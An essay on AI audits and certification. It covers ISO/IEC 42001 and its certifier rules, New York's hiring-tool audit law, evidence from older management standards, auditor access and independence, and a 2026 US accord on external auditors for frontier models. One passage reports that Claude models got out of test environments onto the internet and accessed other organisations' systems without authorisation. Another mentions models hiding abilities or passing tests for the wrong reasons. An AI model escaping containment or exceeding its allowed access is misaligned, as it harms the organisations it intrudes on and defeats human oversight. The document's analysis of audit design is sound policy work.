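An annex on audit time uses the number of people who work on the client's AI systems as its starting point. Audits could therefore be short for companies with few staff whose systems affect many people, such as a company with five engineers whose software scores a million applicants. The draft includes factors for adjusting the time, so the length of an audit depends heavily on how certifiers apply them.

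Certifiers must also have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. According to a note, this isn't product liability cover, so it wouldn't compensate an applicant for a wrong score.

### Certificates held by AI developers

Several large developers have announced certificates that differ considerably in scope. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced one for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several companies. In March 2025, Microsoft announced one for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Customers who use a different product from either company have to check whether a later certificate covers it.

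Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system in January 2025. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, by the end of September 2026, the company had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. These incidents don't prove that the certifier made a mistake, and the certificate was not a promise about how Claude would behave, because the standard allows for failures and requires a company to find and correct them.

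Some companies' wording encourages this misreading. In October 2025 IBM described its Granite 4.0 models as the first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification, although the standard applies to management systems, not models. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies to put a management system certification mark on a product because buyers might think the product itself was certified.

### Assessing the product instead

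A product assessment would examine the loan scorer itself. An assessor might measure its error rate for self-employed applicants, test whether the reasons it gives reflect how it produced the score, and compare both results with a pass mark. The results would apply to version 3.2 of the scorer and might not hold for version 3.3. A management certificate, by contrast, remains valid when the model changes. The two complement each other because a management system is supposed to ensure that someone repeats the tests after each update.

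According to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, a product certifier can take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account to avoid checking the same thing twice. The certifier would still need a product scheme, a set of rules on what to test, how to test it, who may do so and how long the result is valid.

Two planned standards would help people write or apply such rules. ISO/IEC 42007 is to offer a high-level framework and guidance for developing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. Its European counterpart, prEN 18285, is to provide a conformity assessment framework for AI. Portail Qualité still listed both as under development in July 2026. Judging by its title, ISO/IEC 42007 will help people who write a credit-scoring scheme to choose tests and pass marks but won't supply any.

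The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap for the loan scorer, because it lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own conformity. Once the high-risk duties apply, the software company could declare that its scorer meets the Act's requirements even if no independent person has tested it.

### New York's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers may use the software only if the audit took place within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in advance.

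The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish that ratio and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also don't settle how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit may leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if the employer discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) found further problems with the reliability of the data and the range of demographic groups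 covered. They work for an audit firm that sells software for complying with the law, but their criticisms would also apply to their own product.

Most of the employers examined in *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) had posted neither an audit report nor a notice to candidates. The study's 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

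These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. Some used no such tool, and others could decide that theirs didn't influence decisions enough for the law to cover it. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one ignoring the law. An employer whose audit went badly also has an incentive to conclude that it is exempt.

The city department responsible for enforcement did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's auditors made to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

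Relying on complaints was a poor design because candidates who never receive a notice don't know they have anything to complain about. The refused loan applicant would be in the same position if the bank didn't tell her about the scorer. However, because Local Law 144 requires publication, students could count the missing audits and see that the law was failing. Nobody could do this for ISO/IEC 42001, which lets companies keep their audit reports private.

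### Paperwork and practice under older standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good evidence on whether certified companies treat people better. In a blog post for BSI, *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, Adams describes early adopters that worried about explaining black-box systems and about staff trusting outputs blindly. Many planned to introduce controls later, and few monitored their AI beyond what their existing procedures required. Some that already had security or quality certificates thought updating their existing controls would be enough. This could be sensible for access rights or staff training, but a security control won't detect a misleading reason in a refusal letter. BSI sells standards and certification, so it had little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

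Researchers know much more about ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which has the same basic design. It requires a company to set environmental objectives and manage its performance, but it doesn't limit how much the company may pollute. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences in past emissions and compliance with the law.

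In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), based on nine case studies of certified organisations in Canada, Olivier Boiral described systems that existed largely for show, with documents that had little to do with employees' daily work. In a later article he compared certificates to university degrees and said some organisations prepare for audits the way students cram shortly before an exam.

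These findings are compatible, because an average improvement can include many firms that changed nothing. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) tested this directly and found that, among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that had implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly. A certificate alone doesn't show an outsider how thoroughly a facility has implemented the standard.

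The research on ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is less useful here because much of it measures financial performance. Hsu, Wang and Lu (2016) found that certification had no significant effect on firms' financial results, while Podrecca and colleagues (2022) found higher profitability. Neither result shows whether certified firms had fewer security breaches. To judge ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, researchers should compare how many applicants certified and uncertified lenders wrongly refuse and how many of those refusals they correct, not whether certified lenders win more customers.

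How auditors are paid also affects what they report. ISO/IEC 42006 stops a certifier from advising its clients, but the client still chooses the certifier and pays its fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to submit pollution audits. Normally each plant hired its own auditor, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it.

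For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution. AI certifiers in Europe or America may well be more honest than the auditors in Gujarat, because accreditation bodies supervise them. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that independence depends on who selects and pays the auditor, and regulators could copy its design for AI audits.

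### What an auditor needs to see

An honest and competent auditor still needs evidence, and documents provide only part of it. For the loan scorer, the needs might look like this:

| What the auditor wants to find out | What she needs |
|---|---|
| Whether the tested model is the one in use | Digital fingerprints of both, and the logs |
| Whether the stated reasons are faithful | Permission to change applications and run the model again |
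| Whether it treats groups differently | Real decisions and repayments, from a sample that she chooses herself |
| Why it counted another person's debts | The code that matches records, and the design documents |
| Whether anyone corrects mistakes | Complaint files, and private interviews with officers |

A standard management system audit can cover the last row well, but the middle three rows require technical work that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't prescribe.

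Auditors of leading AI models have mostly had black-box access, which lets them submit inputs and read outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more. With only black-box access, auditors can try just a tiny fraction of possible inputs, can't study a system's components separately, and may be misled by a model that does well on the test questions for the wrong reasons. When they find a fault, they learn little about its cause.

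They want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's parameters and internal calculations, search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, and retrain it to see whether harmful abilities are merely hidden. Outside-the-box access, as they call it, lets the auditor read the code, documentation, training data and results of the developer's internal tests, which help in deciding where to look.

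Their argument is much stronger for language models than for the loan scorer. The scorer has four inputs, so an auditor could test every combination of 50 values for each with 50⁴, or 6.25 million, queries. At a thousand queries a second, this would take less than two hours and give her a nearly complete record of the model's behaviour. No auditor could do the same for a model that accepts any text. But even with a perfect record of the scorer's behaviour, she would need outside-the-box access to find out that the software company matches debts to applicants by name alone, because the matching happens before the data reaches the model.

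Developers object that wider access increases the risk of theft. A copy of a model's parameters could be worth billions of dollars, and a thief could remove the model's safeguards. Developers also have to protect trade secrets and the personal data in their training sets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that lets them run white-box tests without copying the parameters. Contracts could also penalise leaks.

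These measures address most of the objection about theft, though each additional person with access adds some risk, and a small audit firm may be easier to hack than a large developer. The measures are also expensive. The secrecy objection is weaker, because financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts without publishing them. A developer could reasonably refuse to let auditors take the model away, but it has little excuse for withholding its internal test results from them.

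Auditors with access may still lack a good method. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### The American commitments on outside auditors

Interest in outside audits grew quickly in the United States during 2026. In September the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) listed proposals from state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and industry. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models, which are the most advanced general-purpose models. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers:

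- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. It originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some in early December after meeting Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and publish a roadmap for its controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. No date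 has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

The companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor might at first have little to check the controls against. If she helped write the standards, she would later be judging her own work. A certifier bound by ISO/IEC 42006 couldn't do that, but the accord has no such rule.

It is also unclear what the auditors will assess. Under the accord, they check whether a company's controls operate as intended. This resembles a management system audit, and an auditor could do it without ever running a model. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, instead commits companies to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Taken literally, this would require tests of the models and much more of the access that Casper and colleagues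 describe.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and reports that list what the auditor left out. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it would probably benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Her criticism is still sound, and the results from Gujarat suggest going further than disclosure and having someone other than the developer choose the auditor.

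Finding auditors whom everyone trusts may be difficult. Firms like Schellman know how to audit controls, but the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models are often small research groups. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of these evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on AI risk. A developer could hire both kinds of auditor, since the accord doesn't limit it to one.

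Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the board committee, and none of the accord's four layers includes publishing them. Customers and the public could therefore know that a company has hired an auditor but not what the auditor found. At a minimum, each company could publish the auditor's name, the scope of the work, the access it gave the auditor and the number of serious problems still unresolved, none of which would help anyone steal a model.
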